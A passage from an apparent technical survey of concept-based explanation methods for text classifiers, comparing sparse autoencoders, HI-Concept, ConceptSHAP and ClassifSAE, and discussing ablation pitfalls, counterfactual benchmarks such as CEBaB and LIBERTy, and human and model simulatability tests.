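The sparse autoencoder in the earlier example rebuilt the software story from two features. The first had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an activation of 3.5, and the second had the direction (0, −1, 0) and an activation of 1.2. The first feature contributes 3.5 to the score for "Sci/Tech", which has weights (0.2, 0, 1.1), and 3.5 to the score for "Business", which has weights (1, 0, 0.5). The second contributes 0 to both. These contributions add up exactly to the scores of the reconstructed state. But the original scores were 3.7 for "Sci/Tech" and 3.5 for "Business", so the reconstruction has turned the 0.2 lead that decided the label into a tie.

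Kůr and colleagues prove that the average error in the score (a root mean square over the texts) can't exceed the average reconstruction error multiplied by a constant L, the most that the rest of the classifier can magnify a change. For a linear output layer and a single label, L is the length of the label's weight vector, which is 1.12 in the example. The reconstruction error there has length 0.3, so the error in the "Sci/Tech" score can be at most 0.34. The actual error was 0.2.

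In a test with an image classifier, the error just before the last layer was only about a quarter of the limit, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the output layer was not very sensitive. This supports judging completeness by the predictions instead of by reconstruction error.

The exact result holds for label scores but not for probabilities, because softmax is non-linear. It applies to ClassifSAE, which has a linear decoder, when only a linear output layer follows. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept decode with a two-layer network, so their contributions need not add up to the reconstructed score. In the image test with a non-linear decoder, the sum differed from that score by 0.06 to 0.25 with gradient-times-input and by 0.87 to 4.46 with occlusion. Kůr and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for this case, but it was hundreds of times larger than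 the actual error, so it offers little practical assurance.

Contributions can add up to the score and still give a misleading account. The invented review "Silly plot, flat acting." had a score of 3 for "negative", with 2 from "bad plot" and 1 from "bad acting". The alternative factorisation, which had one direction for general complaints and another for "plot rather than acting", also accounts for the full 3, but attributes all of it to the general complaint.

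### HI-Concept's own results

Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept on IMDB and AG News with three classifiers: BERT, the text-generating model T5, and a six-layer network trained from scratch. Every method extracted ten concepts. Impact, their main measure of influence, is the average change in the classifier's probabilities after the removal of one concept. For BERT, the results included:

| Method | IMDB, RAcc | IMDB, impact | AG News, RAcc | AG News, impact |
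|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 98.69% | 0.038 | 86.83% | 0.028 |
| PCA | 96.68% | 0.002 | 99.79% | 0.001 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.84% | 0.050 | 93.46% | 0.025 |
| HI-Concept | 94.53% | 0.104 | 99.90% | 0.058 |

Concepts can have high completeness but little influence on the classifier's decisions. On AG News, PCA recovered nearly every prediction, yet removing one of its directions changed almost nothing. HI-Concept had at least twice the impact of the other methods in the table, but the lowest recovery accuracy on IMDB.

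The advantage was greatest with T5. On AG News, removing one HI-Concept concept changed recovery accuracy by 52.20 points on average, but ConceptSHAP's recovery accuracy there was already zero, so removing a concept could not lower it. HI-Concept was beaten on impact only on AG News with the network trained from scratch, where it scored 0.045 and an autoencoder designed to separate independent factors scored 0.049.

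Four annotators also read 100 AG News stories with BERT's predictions and chose up to three words in each that they thought had caused the label. Zhao and colleagues scored each word by its importance to the story's three most active concepts. The chosen words averaged 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP, which shows that HI-Concept highlighted words people found plausible. This is weaker evidence about what BERT used, because the annotators had only the text and the label, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ = 0.41).

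### A benchmark of five methods

Le Bail and colleagues compared five extraction methods on four datasets (AG News, IMDB and the offensive-language and sentiment tasks from TweetEval) with seven language models. Each method had to find 20 concepts. The researchers tuned the settings for both influence and coherence while keeping recovery accuracy above 80%.

All the figures below are averages over the four datasets. "SAE" is the plain TopK autoencoder. Recovery accuracy, in per cent, was high almost everywhere:

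| Classifier | ICA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.5 | 96.5 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 99.1 | 94.1 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-J | 99.5 | 96.1 | 99.4 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 96.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.6 | 89.2 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 96.4 |

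The conditional label-flip rate, also in per cent, varied much more:

| Classifier | ICA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 6.6 | 29.7 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 14.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.9 | 4.0 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-J | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.2 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
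| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |

For coherence, the table gives the adjusted ConceptSim score:

| Classifier | ICA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
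| GPT-J | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

ICA shows the same pattern as PCA. Its 20 concepts together preserve over 99% of BERT's predictions, but removing one flips only about 2.5% of the labels. The high recovery accuracy is therefore misleading on its own, because hardly any single concept could be given as the reason for a label.

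For BERT, HI-Concept has three times the influence of ClassifSAE but much lower coherence. For Llama, ClassifSAE leads on influence as well, by 17.6% to 7.3%. Model size may not explain this reversal, because Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned all the classifiers except the two largest.

Results differ widely between datasets. HI-Concept's 29.7% for BERT is the average of 53.0% on AG News, 38.5% on IMDB, 25.4% on tweet sentiment and only 1.7% on offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reached 10.3%. HI-Concept and ClassifSAE each have the higher flip rate in 14 of the 28 pairs of a model and a dataset. HI-Concept is ahead on average because its leads are larger, as with GPT-J on IMDB (59.3% against 2.1%).

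The plain SAE's high score for Llama also calls for caution because it depends heavily on tweet sentiment. There, removing a feature flipped 28.8% of labels, but the features together recovered only 70.5% of the predictions.

Using conditional influence also affects the ranking. ClassifSAE's concepts are active in at most about 10% of texts, HI-Concept's in 39–62%, and ICA's in every text. ICA's flip rate therefore includes many texts where the activation was close to zero and removing it could hardly matter. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average activation rate gives a rough estimate of global influence. For BERT, the estimate is about 12% for HI-Concept, 2.5% for ICA and 0.9% for ClassifSAE. For Llama, it is 4.5% for HI-Concept and 1.8% for ClassifSAE, so ClassifSAE no longer leads.

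Every result comes from a single random seed, so a small gap, such as the 0.3 points between the plain SAE and ClassifSAE for Mistral, could easily change with a different seed.

### Hidden states the classifier never meets

Setting an activation to zero can create a hidden state that no real text would produce, and the classifier's response to that state may reveal little about its usual behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention, including one that uses sparse autoencoders. All three produced hidden states that differed from natural ones more than samples of natural ones differed from each other.

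Mean ablation is a gentler alternative that replaces a concept's activation with its average. Suppose the activation averages 4 but is 4.5 in one story, where it adds 4.5 to the score of the leading label, which is ahead by 2. Setting the activation to zero removes 4.5 from the score and changes the predicted label. Setting it to the average removes only 0.5, so the label stays the same. Zeroing tests what would happen without the concept, while mean ablation tests what would happen if the story had a typical amount of it.

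*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation of a model's components too aggressive because it required keeping more components to maintain performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds other options, such as replacing a component's value with its value on a different input chosen at random, or searching for the best constant to use instead.

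Setting a concept to zero also has different effects in different methods. ICA centres its data, so zero is a concept's average activation, but in a sparse autoencoder zero means the concept is absent. The benchmark therefore compares something close to mean ablation for ICA with complete removal for ClassifSAE, which probably makes ICA look less influential than it would under an equally severe test.

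HI-Concept's causality loss rewards large changes in the output after a concept is removed, but none of its losses requires the resulting hidden state to be realistic. The decoder could therefore learn to produce an extreme state whenever a concept is missing.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) replaces concept values with values from matched real inputs instead of zeros, and its test uses none of the training losses. Concepts that are inactive in the original input should then account for almost none of the effect. Such a test would be a useful check on HI-Concept.

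### Concepts that cover for one another

When concepts are correlated, removing one may not change the prediction because another carries the same information, as with A and B in the Shapley example. On IMDB in the benchmark, ConceptSHAP recovered over 99% of the predictions of DeBERTa, Pythia-410M and GPT-J, yet removing any one concept flipped 0.00% of the labels. The concepts were active in 43–49% of the reviews on average, roughly the share of reviews with one label. Several of them probably repeated the same positive or negative judgement, so the remaining concepts could still support the label when one was removed.

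Removing several concepts together can reveal whether they duplicate one another. For Pythia-1B on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues grouped the concepts by the label they were most associated with, then removed the most active 25%, 50% and 70% of a group, and finally all of it. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. With the plain SAE, accuracy fell less at first, but the loss caught up with ClassifSAE's once the whole group was removed, which suggests that the plain SAE's concepts duplicated one another.

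Later layers can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer (a layer that mixes information between tokens) from a language model caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair in many later layers and warned that it makes important components look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find backup components, by removing the main ones and then looking for others that have become important.

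In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensation is already happening before the removal, so nothing needs repairing. Suppose one component adds 4 to a score and a later one always subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by 3 instead of 4. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined followed a linear rule of this kind.

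Later layers cannot compensate if the concepts come from just before a linear output layer, because only that layer follows. Compensation could matter somewhat for the left-to-right models in the benchmark, where one block remains, and much more for concepts from early layers.

### What remains of the trade-off

HI-Concept trains on a quantity very close to the benchmark's measure of influence, so Le Bail and colleagues describe its lead as expected. Their own method has a similar advantage on coherence, because its penalty favours concepts that are active in few texts, and the texts in a narrow set tend to be more alike.

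*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that researchers may spend effort on changes that improve a noisy measure without improving the autoencoder. Relying on a single measure increases this risk. *SAEBench* (2025) found that one family of autoencoders was much better at separating concepts despite slightly worse reconstruction, so anyone comparing autoencoders on reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

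Removing other concepts as a control reduces the problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also favoured the prediction. Ranjbar and colleagues also used random removals, and HI-Concept still did much better than their own bottleneck model on AG News. HI-Concept's influence is therefore not just a result of the measure Zhao and colleagues chose. However, a decoder that exaggerates the effect of important concepts could also pass this test.

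Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully reconcile influence with coherence. Their results for individual datasets support a weaker claim. ClassifSAE beats HI-Concept on both in 14 of the 28 model-dataset pairs, and HI-Concept beats ClassifSAE on both in three, all on IMDB. Only the remaining 11 require a choice between more influential concepts and more coherent ones.

Even some of those 11 are doubtful. On IMDB, the unadjusted ConceptSim scores of all five methods are between 0.29 and 0.31 for every model. HI-Concept's large lead in influence on this dataset comes with almost no loss in measured coherence, perhaps because ConceptSim can't distinguish narrow concepts from broad ones in long reviews.

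The clearest trade-off is on AG News. With DeBERTa, removing a HI-Concept concept flips 81.3% of the labels in the stories where it is active, compared with 23.6% for ClassifSAE, whose concepts are more coherent. But HI-Concept's concepts are active in 26% of the stories on average, close to the 25% that each of the four topics accounts for. Concepts that just copied the labels would also be very influential and only moderately coherent, so the trade-off may partly be between broad concepts that repeat the label and narrower ones that subdivide it. The averages can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't show whether two stories with the same predicted label activate different concepts.

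## Testing concepts by changing the text

Setting a concept's activation to zero shows whether the classifier depends on a direction in its hidden states, but not whether it depends on the idea the direction is named after. Suppose a direction in a news classifier is named "corporate takeover" but responds to large sums of money. Removing it changes many "Business" labels, so takeovers appear to be the reason. Yet if someone rewrites a takeover story so that the two companies sign a supply contract for the same sum instead, the label doesn't change.

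The direction and the notion therefore have separate effects. With the classifier written as f(x) = g(h(x)),

effect of the direction = g(h(x) without the direction) − f(x)

effect of the notion = f(x′) − f(x)

The counterfactual x′ is the text as it would read if the notion were different and everything else stayed the same. Changing the notion can have a larger effect than removing one direction that represents it, for instance when other directions also represent it and remain in place. An explanation that cites takeovers implies a claim about the effect of that notion, and anyone who has x′ can check the claim.

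### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Counterfactuals are hard to find because people don't normally write the same review twice with only their opinion of the food changed. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write them. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review to change or remove the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers then marked the opinion of each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the opinion of the aspect had changed as intended.

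A simplified review from the paper shows the design:

| Text | Change | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | none | 4 |
| "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." | food, positive to negative | 2 |
| "Excellent decor, but rude waiter." | food, positive to unknown | 3 |
| "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | service, negative to positive | 5 |

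To find the effect of the food on a classifier, one runs it on the original and on the edited text and subtracts the probabilities. The figures below are invented, for the edit from excellent to terrible lobster:

| Predicted stars | Original | Edited | Actual effect | Effect according to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
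| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

An explanation method's error is the distance between the last two columns, averaged over many pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues measure this distance in three ways. The cosine distance compares only the pattern of the changes and is nearly perfect here, at 0.03. The difference in length compares only their overall size and is 0.29, because the explanation underestimates the effect. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance reflects both and is 0.33.

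Averaging the actual effects shows what moves a classifier in general. The table compares the change in human ratings with the change in the ratings predicted by a BERT classifier when an opinion goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

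BERT ranks the aspects in the same order of importance as people do but reacts more strongly to service and ambiance. A faithful explanation of BERT should reproduce the right-hand column, including these stronger reactions.

### How the explanation methods did

Abraham and colleagues compared several explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of terrible food on the lobster review, the baseline finds another customer's review with bad food, good decor and bad service, and subtracts the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. For BERT, the errors included:

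| Method | Cosine | Difference in length | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which both work with directions, predicted the pattern of changes no better than random guessing. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because matching and regression use both the old and new opinions of the food, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP give the same answer whether a complaint turns into praise or disappears. INLP, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers to detect a concept and removes the directions they use, has the same disadvantage but still had the lowest cosine error. Removing directions can therefore sometimes predict a concept's effect, though it did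 not work for GPT-2, where INLP's cosine error was 1.00.

Abraham and colleagues adapted ConceptSHAP to score the four given aspects, whereas the original method discovers its own concepts. These results therefore don't show how well discovered concepts would perform.

### Edits that change too much

The test is reliable only if the edits change the intended concept and little else. One pair of texts in CEBaB is labeled as differing only in ambiance, which goes from negative to unknown. The texts are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated one star, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated five. The edit reversed the customer's overall opinion, so the four-star difference is weak evidence of ambiance's effect. On average, removing a complaint about ambiance raised the human rating by 0.91 stars.

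Human edits are also expensive. Workers received 25 cents per edit, so the 12,790 edited texts cost about $3,200, not counting the cost of checking and rating them. The edits covered four aspects of one kind of text, so a news classifier with 20 concepts would need a new set of edits.

Language models write edits more cheaply but can make unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. When they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too. The difference in score between the original and the rewrite then reflects both the changed attribute and the corrected typos.

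Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a negative film review full of typos has a score of −2 for "positive". Rewriting it to be positive also fixes the typos, and the new version scores 3. Rewriting that version to be negative again gives −1.5, because the typos don't come back. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original gives an effect of 5. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives 4.5, which leaves out the 0.5 due to spelling.

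Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effects simply add to the score. The Shorebreak edit would break the first condition because switching from "hated" to "loved" and back reverses the overall verdict each time, so the unwanted change would not cancel out.

### Changes that spread to other concepts

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human editing by generating the texts from an artificial world with known rules. The rules form a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it and a random number. In the model for job applications, one equation is

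education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise, rounded to a whole number

The model encodes a white woman aged 33–44 as race 2, age 1 and gender 0. With noise of 0.2, the sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to 1 (male) with the same noise raises the sum to 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Education affects work experience, certificates and the candidate's quality, so these can change too. The equations are deliberate simplifications with built-in inequalities, not estimates of how the real world works.

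GPT-4o then writes one personal statement from the original list of concepts and another from the changed list. Both use the same outline, taken from a real statement, and the same invented background details. Toker and colleagues also turn off GPT-4o's random word selection so that chance differences in wording don't affect the comparison.

| Dataset | Text | Label | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
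| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | post asking for medical advice | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | personal statement | three levels of quality | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts, counting the label.

LIBERTy and CEBaB measure different kinds of effect. In LIBERTy, changing the gender can also change the degree, so a classifier that ignored gender but rewarded degrees would still show an effect of gender. This total effect is useful for studying how a hiring system treats men and women overall. Testing whether gender itself was a reason for a label requires an edit that leaves education unchanged.

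The generator can also introduce changes beyond the intended one. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the candidate's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. But the new statement also mentions opportunities to lead teams, which the original doesn't, and a classifier might respond to that instead. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so they count such side effects as part of the concept's effect, while a reader who takes the concept's name literally would consider them errors.

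Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values. They found only 84.7% in the CV statements, perhaps because GPT-4o avoids stating sensitive attributes.

### The ranking of methods

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 for the tasks, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They report the error (the average of CEBaB's three distances) and order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes. Random ranking would score 0.5 if there were no ties.

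| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
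| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Removing directions (LEACE, disease only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | not tested |

The best method finds similar texts using the hidden states of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label. Its average is high partly because it explains DeBERTa well, and that model is of the same type and trained for the same task. For GPT-4o, its lead over the next best method is only 0.04. Even the best averages are far from the ideal error of 0 and order-faithfulness of 1.

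Matching also reveals little about a classifier's internal workings, because it only runs the classifier on other texts to estimate how the prediction would change. The methods that do examine those workings did poorly. When Toker and colleagues ranked concepts by overall importance, ConceptSHAP's order-faithfulness was between 0.33 and 0.45 on the three datasets. As in CEBaB, this version of ConceptSHAP scored concepts supplied in advance, using directions trained on labelled examples.

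Earlier research found that edits by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that these edits did well there because the reference texts were also small edits, written by people. In LIBERTy, the reference follows the equations, which the editing model isn't given. The reversal shows that a method's rank depends on which counterfactual the researchers count as correct.

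### Sensitivity to gender, race and age

LIBERTy can also show how strongly a concept affects each model's predictions. The measure is the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance used for ablation. The "true effect" is the change in the label according to the equations.

| | Violence: gender | Violence: race | Violence: age | Violence: department | CV: gender | CV: race | CV: age |
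|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.27 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to avoid bias. Their data only partly support this. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the only proprietary model of the five they explained. Llama, whose weights are public, is even less sensitive than GPT-4o in the violence data, but it reacts just as weakly to the nurse's department. GPT-4o's reaction to race in the same data is stronger than the true effect.

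Some of the low values also have a simpler explanation. Neither model was trained on LIBERTy's texts, so neither could learn the artificial links in them, such as the one between age and violence. Comparing a model before and after its safety training would better test the proposed cause.

### Counterfactual chains and causal graphs

CEBaB and LIBERTy test concepts that researchers chose in advance. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that starts without any predefined concepts. The method explains a language model that classifies texts by following instructions, and uses the same model to carry out most of the steps.

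The model labels the texts, then reads small batches with equal numbers of each predicted label and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels. For each text, it then records which labels each concept supports. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya", which the model labels "not tasty". The concept "softness" supports "not tasty", while "colour" supports "tasty". A concept that is absent from the text supports neither label, and one that is present but doesn't help to decide supports both. The method drops concepts that rarely favour some labels over others.

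The original texts contain few combinations of concepts, so the model edits them to create more. It goes through the concepts one by one, picks a label at random for each, and rewrites the text to add or remove the concept's support for that label. For example, when asked to make softness support "tasty", it changes "mushy" to "firm". The method keeps the new text only if the model's own annotation confirms the change and at most one or two other concepts have changed. The next edit starts from the accepted text, forming a chain. Each original text gets 11 rounds of edits, with every concept edited once per round.

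Finally, a causal discovery algorithm looks for patterns of dependence in the enlarged collection and draws a graph with arrows from some concepts to others and from some to the predicted label.

On LIBERTy's disease texts, three models (Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b) proposed four or five concepts each, including fever, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light. All the concepts correspond to symptoms in the equations that generated the texts, but none of the models proposed dizziness or headache. The IMDB concepts are less informative because some, such as "enjoyment", "recommendation" and "overall quality", come close to restating that a review is positive.

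The annotations make this problem worse because a concept's value is a set of labels. If the model annotates "enjoyment" as supporting "positive", the value already includes a possible answer. Predicting the label from several such values is similar to counting how many concepts support each label.

To evaluate the graphs, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues predicted each model's label from the concepts with arrows leading directly to it. On IMDB, accuracy was 80–84%, compared with an average of 75–78% for sets that lacked at least one of those concepts. For diseases, the corresponding figures were 63–67% and 56–61%. The advantage is consistent but modest, and the averages include sets with very few concepts. The tests measure only how well concepts predict the label, so they don't show whether the graph correctly estimates the size of an edit's effect.

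A more basic weakness is that one model classifies the texts, proposes the concepts, writes the edits and judges whether they worked. If it confuses fatigue with fever, it may do so at every stage and approve its own faulty edits. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues recommend checks by people or other models.

### Matching a discovered concept to an edit

A direction from ClassifSAE or HI-Concept needs a name before anyone can edit its notion. If the name is wrong, the edit will test the wrong notion. Recording the concept's activation before and after the edit helps to reveal this. Suppose that ablating a concept changes the label of a text, and an editor then removes the named notion from it:

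| Activation after the edit | Label after the edit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | changes as in the ablation | the name and the influence are both right |
| falls | stays the same | the ablation exaggerated the influence, or the edit added another reason for the label |
| stays the same | changes | the notion matters, but this direction doesn't represent it |
| stays the same | stays the same | the name is wrong, or the edit failed |

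The edit should remove the concept rather than reverse it, because setting an activation to zero corresponds to the concept's absence. The two edits can have very different effects. In CEBaB, removing a complaint about the food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 stars on average, while turning the complaint into praise raised the rating by 1.90.

An existing benchmark helps only when its concepts match the discovered ones. CEBaB, for example, has a single "service" aspect, so if a method discovers slow service and rude staff as separate concepts, an edit to that aspect might change either or both.

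The agency mark in Le Bail and colleagues' basketball story would be easy to test. Deleting "(AFP) AFP" leaves the rest of the story unchanged, so if the label then changed from "World" to "Sports", the change would be due to the mark. Sarcasm is much harder to test because no particular string carries it. Rewriting a sarcastic tweet to state the complaint plainly also replaces its positive words with negative ones, and the classifier may be responding to those words rather than to the sarcasm.

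## Testing whether the explanation helps predict the label

A simulatability test covers the whole explanation, including the names that readers see, whereas deleting "(AFP) AFP" from a story tests one concept. Someone studies the explanation and then predicts which label the classifier will give to a text. The predictions should improve if the explanation describes the classifier well and its names make sense.

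Poché and colleagues, whose ConSim framework applies such tests to discovered concepts, divide them into three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator (the person or language model making the predictions) reads a description of the task and, optionally, a list of the concepts that matter to each label. In the learning phase, it sees example texts with the classifier's labels and, optionally, the concepts that contributed to each one. In the evaluation phase, it gets new texts with no labels or explanations and predicts what the classifier would answer. The score is

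simulatability = new texts where the simulator and the classifier give the same label / all new texts

Suppose the list of concepts connects the "(AFP) AFP" mark with "World". A simulator that has read the list might correctly predict "World" for a new basketball story that carries the mark. Without the list, it would probably answer "Sports". The benefit of an explanation is the difference between the simulator's scores with and without it.

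Readers see the new texts without explanations because an explanation of a text can reveal its label. A reader who sees that all the active concepts favour "World" can predict "World" without understanding the classifier.

### Tests with people

In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested HI-Concept by asking people to predict the classifier's label for 100 random AG News stories. The participants then saw the same stories with highlighted words and topic keywords from HI-Concept, and predicted again. For comparison, the researchers also used explanations from ConceptSHAP and Polyjuice, which generates altered versions of a sentence to find which words matter.

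| Explanation | Correct predictions | Seconds per question | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Polyjuice | 73.5% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 72.5% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 10.6 | 2.7 |

HI-Concept's explanations raised participants' accuracy in predicting the label by 8 percentage points, while ConceptSHAP's lowered it by 4. Participants also saw the ConceptSHAP explanations when reading the stories a second time, so familiarity alone probably doesn't account for the improvement with HI-Concept. The participants agreed well with one another (Cohen's κ = 0.74).

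An explanation could help people predict the labels in this test without showing them anything specific to the classifier. Zhao and colleagues' BERT classifier gives the true label for about 94% of AG News stories, so anyone who sorted the stories correctly would predict nearly all of its labels. Highlighting "league" and "coach" may simply have helped people recognise a sports story.

Sun and colleagues recruited 24 people through the survey site Prolific to test ECO-Concept, their classifier with built-in concepts. The test used 20 beer reviews and 20 AG News stories, with three people answering each question. Participants first classified the texts without help, then saw one method's explanation and predicted the model's label.

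| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | AG News: correct | AG News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Each accuracy with an explanation is based on 60 answers, from three people for each of 20 texts. ECO-Concept beat COCKATIEL by only one correct answer on the beer reviews (59 to 58) and two on AG News (52 to 50). The methods also explain different classifiers. ECO-Concept and ProtoTEx, which compares texts with learned prototypes, explain their own predictions, while the other two explain a separate RoBERTa classifier. On the beer reviews, people were most confident when they saw no explanation.

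Sun and colleagues chose texts on which each classifier was right 80–90% of the time. Someone who knew every true label but nothing about the classifiers could therefore have scored at most 90%. With ECO-Concept, participants scored 98.3% on the beer reviews, so they must have predicted some of the classifier's mistakes.

Participants had an easy way to predict the label. Both human studies showed the explanation together with the text whose label was to be predicted, and Sun and colleagues also displayed how much each concept contributed to the choice of label. In ECO-Concept these contributions add up to the label scores, so a participant could find the answer by checking which label had the larger total. The result shows that people could read the explanations, but not that they learned how the classifier treats other texts.

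### ConSim

Comparing many methods with enough human participants is very expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models as simulators. They ran GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 settings, each a combination of dataset, classifier, extraction method and other choices, for about $7 in total. The four datasets were IMDB, TweetEval emotion, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and BIOS reduced to its ten most common occupations. The five classifiers were DistilBERT, T5, a version of each with positive hidden states, and Llama 3 8B.

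Each test used 40 texts, 20 for the learning phase and 20 for the evaluation phase. The classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half wrongly. In a random sample, most of the classifier's labels would be correct, so a simulator could score well just by classifying the texts itself. With the even split, a simulator that always gives the true label scores about 0.5.

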